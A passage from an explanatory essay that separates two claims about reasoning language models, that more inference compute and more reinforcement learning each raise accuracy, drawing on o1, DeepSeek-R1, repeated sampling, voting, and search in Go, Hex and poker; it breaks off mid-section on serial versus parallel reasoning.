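# Inference Scaling and Reinforcement-Learning Scaling in Reasoning Models: Two Claims Often Treated as One

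## The two claims and how they came to be merged

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long stretch of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024, it reported two findings. The model's answers improved when it used more computation on a question, and they also improved after more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Many later accounts treated these as a single finding, usually under the name "test-time compute". But the first claim is about how a finished model performs when given more computation and the second is about how the model is trained, so either could be true without the other.

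### Training a model and running it

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For years, most performance gains came from scaling up pretraining, as Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues note in *s1* (2025).

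Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards answers that score well. For chatbots, the score had usually come from a second model fitted to human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of open models, replaced that second model with a checking function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The check can be as simple as comparing a final number with the known solution or running a program against tests.

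The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of one such procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program scores them. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right attempts get about +1.7 each and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the scores have no effect on training.

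DeepSeek also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between two markers, but it did not reward length. Even so, in R1-Zero, a version DeepSeek trained from the base model with RL alone, the chains grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the same run. The AIME is a contest for strong high-school students, and a program can mark it because every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as training progressed, which is much of the reason people have trouble telling the effect of training from the effect of length.

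Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while it answers. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, approximate it for a standard model as

operations per token ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length),

where the parameters are the weights, the width is the size of the model's internal representation of a token, and the context is the text so far. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations for each token, plus an amount that grows as the text gets longer. For one model, the number of tokens is a fair stand-in for compute. Across models it is not, since a model with 70 billion parameters pays nearly nine times as much per token. Nor are ten chains of 1,000 tokens quite the same expense as one chain of 10,000, because the late tokens of the long chain carry a long context with them.

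Charts of these quantities nearly always have a logarithmic compute axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that such charts make the gains look better than they are. A straight line on them means that each further point of accuracy requires multiplying the compute by a fixed factor. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that an early preview of DeepSeek's model scored 21% on AIME problems with fewer than 1,000 tokens and 66.7% with more than 100,000. If the line between those points is straight, each tenfold increase in tokens added about 23 percentage points, and the next 23 would take a million tokens. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the line cannot stay straight indefinitely, and over a wide enough range it becomes an S-curve.

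### Longer chains, more samples, and search

There are three basic ways to use more inference compute on a question. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to grouping them together, because they use different amounts of compute and fail in different ways.

A model can write one longer chain. Muennighoff and colleagues forced their model to do this by suppressing the marker that ends the chain and adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning. The model often then went back and checked its work. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers out of 30. After about six such interventions, the gains flattened out and the model could fall into loops. Hariri and colleagues point out that an early misconception stays in a single chain unless the model later revises its work.

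Alternatively, a model can answer the same question many times independently, with some rule for choosing which answer to return. Majority vote returns the most common answer. Best-of-n scores each answer and returns the one with the highest score. If a verifier exists, such as a proof checker or a test suite, the rule can be to return an answer that passes.

The arithmetic of repeated sampling matters a good deal in arguments about reasoning models. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

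pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems on which their model Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives the following.

| One-attempt success rate | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
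| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |

The average climbs steeply with each tenfold increase in attempts, and nobody has touched the weights. (In practice researchers do not know p and have to estimate it. Putting the estimate straight into the formula gives a result that is too low on average, so Chen and colleagues draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and use 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in 200 samples then gives a pass@100 of 50% instead of 39%.)

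Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is right. Chen and colleagues describe it as having an oracle pick the best of k samples. Without an oracle, the results can be much worse. Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and raised the number of samples from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Of their practical rules for selecting an answer, the one that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Hariri and colleagues note that best-of-n can even get worse with more samples, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong answer that a flawed scoring method rates highly.

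The remaining option is search over partial solutions, in which the system scores unfinished chains and decides which to continue. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the two common forms. In beam search, the system generates several continuations, keeps the most promising, and repeats. In Monte Carlo tree search, it follows a continuation to the end and passes the value of that ending back to the earlier steps, which guides where it searches next. Unlike sampling, search can abandon a bad start early, but it needs a usable way to score unfinished chains.

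### The two charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, includes two scatter plots of AIME accuracy against compute. Accuracy is pass@1, measured on a single attempt per problem, and compute is on a logarithmic axis with no numbers. The left plot shows training compute, meaning the compute OpenAI spent on RL, and the right shows test-time compute, the time the model spent thinking. Accuracy rises with compute in both. OpenAI also distinguishes the two in the text, writing that RL "teaches the model how to think productively" and that performance improves with more RL and with more thinking time.

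In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord reads each horizontal axis as covering a factor of about 100, with a shallower line for training. The absolute amounts remain unknown, as do two other things that matter more here.

One open question is how OpenAI varied the thinking time. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), a newsletter article, points out that the developers certainly controlled the compute on the left, whereas the dots on the right may come from the model's natural behaviour. OpenAI could have sampled many answers to every problem, grouped them by length, and plotted each group's accuracy. That would show that longer answers were right more often, but not quite that making the model think longer on a given problem makes it more accurate, which is how most people read the chart.

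It is also unclear how many tokens the model used at each dot on the left chart. R1-Zero's chains lengthened as its training went on, and o1's may well have done the same. If so, the training chart includes some inference scaling, because later dots represent models that have had more RL and also write more. OpenAI says that it ran o1 at its maximal test-time setting unless it specified otherwise, but the number of tokens can vary under a fixed setting. The left chart may therefore hold only the exam constant, while the right chart also holds the model constant.

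### How two findings became one

*Reasoning Revealed* merges the two claims most plainly. It attributes most of the new models' gains to "test-time compute, which trains an LLM to think at length". This credits test-time compute, which does not train anything, with an effect of reinforcement learning.

More careful writers did a milder version of the same thing. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the o1 models "were the first to introduce inference-time scaling" by lengthening the chain of thought. The qualification about length matters, because in 2021 Chen and colleagues had already raised the share of their problems that Codex solved from 28.8% to 70.2% by allowing 100 samples per problem instead of one. The emphasis on inference is also odd, since the paper's own contribution is an RL procedure. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes "a new scaling paradigm: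 spending more compute on model inference at run-time". It mentions RL on the chain of thought, but whether future models will get more RL appears only as an open question far down its list of implications.

Executives took up the theme too. UC Today's *Microsoft Ignite 2024* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of a new scaling law in test-time compute in a November 2024 keynote. Nadella was answering doubts about whether AI progress had hit a plateau, and the timing probably helped the merged claim spread. People were looking for a successor to bigger pretraining runs, and "let it think longer" is far easier to explain than a training algorithm whose details OpenAI had not disclosed.

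There is also a better excuse for merging the claims, which is that the two kinds of scaling are hard to separate in practice. *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* (Raschka, 2025) defines inference scaling strictly, as methods that leave the weights unchanged, but notes that training methods that produce longer answers are tied to it, intentionally or not, because longer answers take more compute to generate. A user who moved from GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, to o1 got new weights and a longer chain of thought together and could not get either separately.

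Some writers keep the two claims separate. Briski, in *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, an article for the chip maker Nvidia, lists post-training and test-time scaling as separate laws alongside pretraining. Ord uses the names RL-scaling and inference-scaling. Others still merge them. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), for example, reviews RL-trained models under the heading of inference-time scaling, next to methods that only change the prompt.

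### The claims stated exactly

To distinguish the two claims, let A(model, budget) be the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly when it can use a given budget of inference compute, usually measured in tokens, on each question. The method of using the budget must also stay fixed, since 10,000 tokens in one chain and 10,000 tokens across ten samples can give different scores. A model's inference curve shows how A changes with the budget for that model.

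The inference claim is that A rises with the budget for a fixed model. The claim should specify a range of budgets, because it does not hold for all of them. Hariri and colleagues define a similar curve and stress that the definition does not require it to keep rising. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 has a "sweet spot", past which extra inference time can hurt. Part of a rise can also come from how low budgets are set. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes setting them by cutting the model off mid-chain and requiring an immediate answer, in which case a higher budget raises A partly by letting the model finish.

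The training claim is that RL changes the curve itself. It can do so in three ways, alone or together:

- Height: the trained model scores more at the same budget, so A(trained, B) is greater than A(base, B) for some budget B.
- Slope: each doubling of the budget adds more accuracy than it did before training.
- Usable range: accuracy goes on rising up to a larger budget before it flattens or falls.

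Ord describes two changes in the step from base model to reasoning model: a boost at an equal number of tokens and the ability to use chains of thought about 30 times longer. The changes need not all be improvements. Training could lift the performance curve at small budgets and flatten it at large ones, in which case the curves before and after training might cross.

Forethought ranks the possible changes to the curve by how impressive they are. Shifting the whole curve to the left gives the same accuracy for a constant factor less compute, which is a modest gain when the compute required grows exponentially. A steeper slope or a higher plateau is worth more. On a rising curve, a shift to the left is the same change as an increase in accuracy at a fixed amount of compute. Brown and colleagues found a nearly pure shift between models of different sizes from one family, whose repeated-sampling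 curves had similar slopes but different starting points. Whether RL also only shifts the curve is an empirical question.

With this notation it is also easier to see why people who agree on the data can disagree about the credit. Take four invented scores:

| | 1,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 20% |
| After RL | 25% | 70% |

The total gain, from the top left to the bottom right, is 55 points. If the training comes first, at 1,000 tokens, RL adds 10 points and the longer chain adds 45. If the longer chain comes first, it adds 5 points and RL adds 50. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 40 of the points appear only when the model has both the training and the tokens, and those 40 are credited to whichever change comes last. Anyone who says that most of the gain came from inference, or from RL, has therefore chosen an order, often without saying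 so.

### What "new" can mean

People who ask which of the two claims was the new one may be asking any of three questions.

They may be asking which effect nobody had shown before. The answer depends on how narrowly one describes the effect. The finding that more samples help has a quite different history from the finding that one long chain of reasoning in ordinary language helps across many kinds of problem.

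They may want to know which effect accounts for more of the measured gain between an ordinary model and a reasoning model. Answering this requires measuring A for both models at matching budgets and deciding how to treat the part of the gain that needs both effects. Dates don't help answer it.

Or they may be asking which effect will drive further gains. That depends on how much accuracy the next tenfold increase in each kind of compute adds, and on who pays for it. The size of the first jump is a poor guide. A developer pays for RL once per model, while longer answers add a cost to every question.

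The answers can differ. An old technique might supply most of the measured gain once a new kind of training had made it usable. A new kind of training might also help a lot at first, when developers had spent almost nothing on it, and much less once it cost about as much as pretraining. Interconnects called the left-hand chart on its own "potentially a step-change" in how developers train language models. That was a judgement about training methods, and someone could accept it while believing that most of o1's extra points on the AIME came from the length of its chains.

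## The view that inference scaling was already known from games and repeated sampling

Before o1 appeared in 2024, research on games and language models had already shown that extra computation at answer time helps. Game-playing programs had long become stronger by computing more during play, and from 2021 onwards researchers raised the scores of language models by sampling many answers and choosing among them. Both satisfy the strict form of the inference claim, since the score rises with the budget while the weights stay fixed. How much more these results show depends on how each method turned computation into better answers.

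### Search in Go

Programs for chess and Go work out their moves during the game. Brown and Sandholm note in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) that nearly every AI for games without hidden information does this, because the best move depends only on the current position and what can follow from it. How much this improves play is easiest to see in AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

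AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each move, known as the prior, and a number between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win. A program could simply play the move with the highest prior, which takes one run of the network. AlphaGo Zero normally runs the network many times per move, in a form of Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down a tree of positions that it has already examined. At each position it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far below that move. U is a bonus equal to a constant × the move's prior × √(all visits from this position) / (1 + visits to this move).
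2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, it runs the network there once and stores the priors and the value.
3. It goes back up the path, adds one visit to each move along it, and updates each Q with the new value.
4. When the budget runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

The bonus first sends the search towards moves that the network rates highly, then shrinks for each move as its visits build up. Suppose the constant is 1 and the network gives move A a prior of 0.6 and move B a prior of 0.1. After 100 simulations, 90 have gone through A with an average value of 0.02, and 10 through B with an average of 0.10. A now scores 0.02 + 0.6 × 10/91, or about 0.09, and B scores 0.10 + 0.1 × 10/11, or about 0.19. The next simulation goes through B, and if B's average holds up, B will eventually overtake A in visits and become the move played. The program reaches this choice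 without changing the network's weights, by applying them to positions several moves ahead, where the consequences of a move are easier to judge, and averaging the results.

Silver and colleagues measured how much search helped by entering the bare network, without any lookahead, in a tournament alongside the full program. They rated the players on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The bare network scored 3,055, and the full program, searching for five seconds per move, scored 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, that gap of 2,130 points means the bare network would win about one game in 200,000. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, scored 3,739, well above the bare network and far below the full program.

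For this gain, the program ran its network something like ten thousand times per move instead of once. In training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds on a smaller network. At that speed, five seconds would allow 20,000 simulations, but the larger network in the tournament was presumably slower.

In the same tournament, however, AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, scored 3,144 using search and 176 graphics processors. That was only 89 points more than AlphaGo Zero's network scored without search. Better training had produced roughly the same strength as the older program got from an older network and a great deal of computation during play.

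### An exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured that substitution in Hex, a game in which two players take turns claiming cells on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect one pair of opposite sides. Jones trained agents with AlphaZero, a version of the AlphaGo Zero method for other board games, across a range of board sizes and training budgets. On small boards, a researcher can measure an agent against perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), a later study of similar agents, summarises Jones's training result as Elo rising with the logarithm of training compute, at the same rate on every board size.

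Jones then varied the amount of search during play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses some of the data, notes that the training runs all used searches of 64 nodes, or positions, however many nodes the finished agent used in play. Differences along the play-time axis therefore come entirely from play-time search. The public description of OpenAI's right-hand chart does not mention this control.

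For a fixed level of play, each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent do with about 15 times less search. Since 15 is about 10 to the power 1.18, the rule is

search compute needed ∝ 1 / (training compute)^1.18.

A hundredfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed by a factor of about 225, up to the point where the search was down to a single node. Assuming straight-line trends, a tenfold increase in search compute raised Elo about 85% as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Search compute is spent again at every move, so an agent should rely more on search if it will play few games and more on training if it will play millions.

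The figure of 15 describes one game on small boards, so it can't be assumed to hold for language models, but the form of the result does carry over. Three years before o1, Jones had published both kinds of scaling for the same family of agents and measured how much of one could replace the other.

### Poker, where search came late

In Go, a program can choose a move by searching from the current position alone, but this does not work in games with hidden cards. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a coin toss that only Player 1 can see. Player 1 may sell the coin, which is worth +$0.50 on average if it landed heads and −$0.50 if tails, or may play on and make Player 2 guess how it landed. A right guess costs Player 1 a dollar, and a wrong guess wins Player 1 a dollar. Player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time. If the two selling values are swapped, Player 2 should guess heads three-quarters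 of the time, although the rules of the guess are the same. A program therefore cannot find the right policy by analyzing only the guess.

For this reason, poker programs had typically computed a strategy for the entire game in advance and looked up their actions during play. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so researchers solved a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy a blueprint. Their programs follow it early in a hand, then solve the rest of the hand again in finer detail as they play. To avoid the mistake in the coin game, the new solution has to account for what the opponent could have earned by acting differently.

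They tested this on reduced versions of poker, small enough that they could calculate exploitability exactly. Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does than a perfect one against an opponent who knows its weaknesses, so lower is better. The table gives it in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, for one of the strongest variants of the method.

| Game | Blueprint with 200 groups | The same blueprint plus real-time solving | Blueprint with the most groups, no solving |
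|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 (30,000 groups) |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 49.1 | 41.4 (30,000 groups) |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 (20,000 groups) |

In the small flop game, solving during play helped about as much as making the blueprint 150 times finer. In the turn game, it helped far more than making the blueprint 100 times finer. A crude strategy with solving during play could clearly match or beat a much more detailed one without it. However, the number of groups is not a measure of compute, so these ratios don't give a trade-off between training and test-time compute, as Jones's do.

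Extra computation did not always help. A simpler form of solving, which assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, worked well in most of these tests, but it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 in the large flop game with 30,000 groups.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) reported the full-scale version in *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*. They played their program Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program and the strongest until then. Using only its blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15, so the two were about equal. With the blueprint's least likely actions tidied up, it won by 18, with a margin of 21. With real-time solving, it won by 63, with a margin of 28. In January 2017, Libratus beat four leading professionals by 147 over 120,000 hands.

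Libratus still needed a lot of computation for both training and play. According to Noam Brown's thesis slides, training took 3 million core-hours and cost about $100,000, and play used 1,200 processor cores. A follow-up paper, *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, describes a program that searches only part of the way to the end of a hand. Using a single four-core processor, this program beat two earlier top programs and played at a level that would once have required a supercomputer to develop.

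### Producing a right answer and picking it out

A language model can answer the same question many times, though it has no game tree to search. *Large Language Monkeys*, by Bradley Brown (not the poker researcher) and colleagues, separates coverage, which pass@k measures, from precision, the ability to find the right sample among the others.

Majority voting addresses precision by choosing the most common answer among the samples. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is correct. The speed depends on δ, the difference in probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the second has at least as many votes as the first after n samples is at most e^(−nδ²/2). This bound falls below 1% after about 100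 samples when δ is 30 percentage points and about 900 when it is 10.

Now take a problem that a model gets right 5% of the time. The chance of at least one right answer in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Suppose, though, that the model also gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time and scatters the rest over many others. On average, 50 samples will contain ten copies of that wrong answer and two or three of the right one. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) derives a limit on how often the vote can be right in such a case:

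chance that the vote is right < e^(−N(√p_wrong − √p_right)²),

where N is the number of samples. With these figures the limit is e^(−2.5), or about 8%, and direct calculation puts the true chance at only about 1%. A single attempt had a 5% chance, so voting has made the model worse at this problem. Going up to 200 samples widens the gap further. The right answer is then almost certain to be somewhere in the pile, with a probability above 99.99%, and the vote will return it less than 0.01% of the time.

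If the two rates are swapped, and the right answer appears 20% of the time and its nearest rival 5%, a vote over 50 samples is right about 99% of the time. Voting turns a modest lead into a near-certain win, whether the leading answer is right or wrong. As samples are added, accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the right answer is already the most common one.

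A verifier can pick out a right answer even when most samples are wrong. If it never errs, accuracy rises to pass@k. If it accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, 50 samples in the example above would yield on average 2.5 correct acceptances and 2.4 false ones. An answer picked at random from those accepted would then be right about half the time, ten times as often as a single attempt. Further sampling won't improve this much, because both kinds of acceptance grow in proportion, so the verifier's error rate limits accuracy.

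### Language models before o1

OpenAI itself published early evidence. Taking 100 samples per problem more than doubled the share of programming problems that Codex solved. Another OpenAI paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems on which even the largest models of the time did poorly. Its system generated many solutions to each problem and returned the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. According to *V-STaR* (2024), a later paper on verifiers, this verifier was a language model fine-tuned to predict whether a solution was correct, using labelled solutions sampled for the training problems. The verifier improved results significantly, and it benefited more from additional training data than ordinary fine-tuning did.

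This precedent combines inference scaling with training. The model that writes the solutions stays fixed as the number of samples grows, but the extra samples are useful because a second model was trained to choose among them.

Programming contests let developers use tests instead. AlphaCode (2022), DeepMind's system for such contests, took sampling much further than Codex had. According to Brown and colleagues, its performance was still improving at a million samples per problem. They also mention that one way AlphaCode kept its samples varied was to attach different descriptive tags to the problem from one sample to the next. A million attempts is about twenty doublings from a single attempt, so the idea of using heavy compute at inference was already known by the end of 2022. Most questions, however, do not come with a program that can discard thousands of bad answers.

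*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported a large gain from majority voting, without a verifier. It describes Minerva, a family of Google models with further training on mathematical and scientific text. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, scored 33.6% on the MATH competition problems when it gave one answer per problem, and 50.3% with a majority vote over 64 samples. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 40 samples raised its score from 58.8% to 78.5%. The paper's explanation is that there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few to get it right, so wrong answers tend to split the vote.

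Voting over 256 samples raised the 8-billion-parameter Minerva model's score on MATH from 14.1% to 25.4%, while the 62-billion-parameter model scored 27.6% with a single answer. Assuming answers of similar length, the smaller model used about 33 times as much inference compute as the larger one and still scored slightly lower. Voting reached 97% of the accuracy it achieved with very large numbers of samples after only 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K. Pass@k kept rising after voting had levelled off.

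Brown and colleagues set out in 2024 to map these effects across tasks and models. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model that solved 15.9% of issues in one attempt. Allowed 250 attempts, it solved 56%, against 43% for the best single-attempt system then available. Five attempts with this cheap model also beat one attempt with stronger models on both counts:

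| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

These figures count an issue as solved if any attempt passes the project's tests, so they apply to a developer who has good tests before having the fix. Even then, the tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues had test suites that gave inconsistent results on identical code.

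Over much of the range, coverage rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Brown and colleagues modeled it as log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b, where k is the number of samples and a and b are constants for a given model and task. They proposed this as a possible scaling law for inference, but noted that it was less exact than the laws for training and fitted some curves poorly.

Some of the relative gains were very large. With 10,000 samples, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on contest programming problems, and Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. The Pythia figure may overstate the model's ability, because the scoring looks only at final answers, and some of 10,000 attempts could be right by chance. Brown and colleagues checked for this problem by hand in a much better model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They read 105 chains of thought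 that led to correct answers on GSM8K and judged over 90% of them to be sound. Repeated sampling did not always help. None of the eight Pythia models solved any contest programming problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen little code in training.

Picking the correct answer out of many samples remained difficult. On mathematics problems, voting and scoring by a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) both levelled off at around 100 samples, so going from there to 10,000 added less than a percentage point on MATH.

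Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, studied how best to allocate a limited amount of inference compute. Hariri and colleagues cite them for the finding that adjusting compute to the difficulty of each question can work better than giving every question the same number of samples. Their other main result, reflected in the title, is that a small model with more inference compute can outperform a larger one. The paper appeared in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, and by then researchers had moved on from whether inference compute helped to how to allocate it.

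### Planning the training around the sampling

Jones's trade-off between training and search now has a counterpart for language models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes Train-to-Test scaling laws. The paper is too recent to show that inference scaling was already known, but it is useful here because its models were trained without reinforcement learning.

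A developer chooses the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the number of samples per question k. Training costs about 6ND operations, and sampling costs about 2Nk for each token position in the answers. One of their two models of performance extends the standard formula for pretraining loss with a term for samples:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

L is the model's expected error, E is the part that no amount of compute removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. Each remaining term shrinks as the number of parameters, tokens or samples increases. With k fixed at 1, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law, named after a DeepMind model. That law leads to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. When inference compute is fixed instead, a smaller model can generate more samples, and the best choice shifts towards small models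 trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the laws to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, including 21 they trained themselves to extend the range. One comparison gave every model the same training and inference budgets on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The best model under the standard rule had 455 million parameters and scored 27.3%. Working back from the cost formulas gives about 21 training tokens per parameter and two samples for this model. A model with 37 million parameters, about 3,100 tokens per parameter and 27 samples scored 49.9%. Small models trained for longer did better on all eight tasks, and they kept their advantage after supervised fine-tuning on the three tasks where the team tested it.

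The scores are pass@k, so every comparison assumes a perfect way of picking out the right answer. With voting, a weak model's 27 samples might be much less useful. The models are very small by current standards, and on one task the winning score was 0.14% against 0.07%. The study gives good reason to plan training and sampling together when a reliable checker exists, but little evidence about mathematics questions or open-ended ones without a checker.

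### Exact rules, and search inside the training

Tree search in Go depends on things that a question in ordinary language does not supply. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules, which it used to generate every position in its tree. It could score any simulated game that reached the end, and every game had to end within 722 moves. The poker programs were also given the legal actions and the payoff of each outcome. A chain of thought has no list of legal next steps and no rule for scoring the result. A search over partial arguments would need substitutes for all of these, and unlike the rules of Go, the substitutes could be wrong.

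Sampling complete answers works without rules but needs a checker or a vote, so the precedents are limited to particular kinds of task or a modest range of budgets. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Noam Brown cites the poker, Go and Minerva results as forerunners of o1, but asks whether any general method existed for language models. He had earlier said in a podcast interview with Imbue (2023) that researchers were scaling up the training of language models while the cost of inference stayed fixed.

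The Go result also separates the two kinds of compute less cleanly than the ratings suggest. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and for every move of those games it ran a search of 1,600 simulations. It recorded π, the share of visits that each move received, and z, the eventual winner. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights,

where v is the network's value and p its priors. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the priors towards the choices that the search made. Since search usually picks stronger moves than the bare network would, the network was always learning to imitate a better player than itself. DeepMind (2017) describes the cycle: the updated network goes back into the search, which then produces stronger games to learn from. The first training run took three days and 4.9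 million games, and the larger one behind the tournament ratings took 40 days and 29 million.

The bare network's 3,055 points are therefore partly a product of search during training. The same is true of Hex, where the "training compute" in Jones's exchange rate includes a 64-node search to choose moves in the training games. Switching off search during play shows how much it adds to the finished program, but not how strong the network would have become if it had been trained without search. Neither experiment tested that. This matters when AlphaGo Zero is cited as proof that inference scaling came first, because its developers were already using inference compute to train it.

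## The view that the new thing was a general way to spend inference compute

Noam Brown, who worked on Libratus before helping develop o1 at OpenAI, accepts that work on games showed the value of inference compute long before 2024. In his 2026 Stanford lecture, he presents the long chain of thought as the general method that language models had lacked. On this view, o1's contribution was a way of spending compute that works in many subjects and needs neither a game's rules nor a separate verifier.

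### What "general" means here

In a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown contrasted language models with game programs, which used general neural networks but domain-specific methods of thinking for longer, such as tree search in Go. A chain of thought is text, so a language model can use one on any problem that someone can write down.

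Two older methods for language models also work without rules. One is majority voting, whose gains level off early. The other is prompted chain of thought, in which a user gets an ordinary model to write out its steps by asking for them or showing it examples. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore* (2026), Brown says that a single score per benchmark stopped making sense once prompted chains of thought improved results, and that this was clear once there were reasoning models. So he doesn't regard o1 as the first model to gain from writing out its reasoning. His claim makes most sense if it means that the gains now continue over far more tokens.

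In the 2024 interview, Brown recalls that the team had often discussed how to get a model to notice a mistake and go back. As a baseline, they had the model think for longer, and backtracking and self-correction appeared almost by themselves. Lightman, who had spent years trying to make language models better at mathematics, says the new model beat all the team's purpose-built systems on their mathematics tests.

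Brown does not think that every question benefits from more thinking. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan could think about it for two years and be no more likely to get it right. More thinking does help with a Sudoku puzzle, because anyone can recognise a correct solution and could in theory find one by trying enough combinations. Brown calls the difference in difficulty between finding and checking an answer the generator-verifier gap, and he defines reasoning problems as the ones that benefit from more thinking. This makes "long chains help with reasoning" true by definition. The claim is empirical only if there is an independent way to tell which problems will benefit, and Brown's test is whether answers are easier to check than to find. A long chain needs no external verifier, but the model must still be able to recognise a good answer when it writes one.

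In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Brown calls Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, an "existence proof" that reasoning models can do well on tasks whose results are hard to check. The product is decent evidence that the models' skills carry over from mathematics. It is weaker evidence about inference scaling, since its popularity is not a measure of how much worse its reports would be with a tenth of the compute.

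### Why one long chain differs from many short ones

Brown calls a chain of thought inherently serial, whereas best-of-n and voting are parallel. A later step in a chain can use or correct an earlier one, but the model writes each parallel sample without seeing the others.

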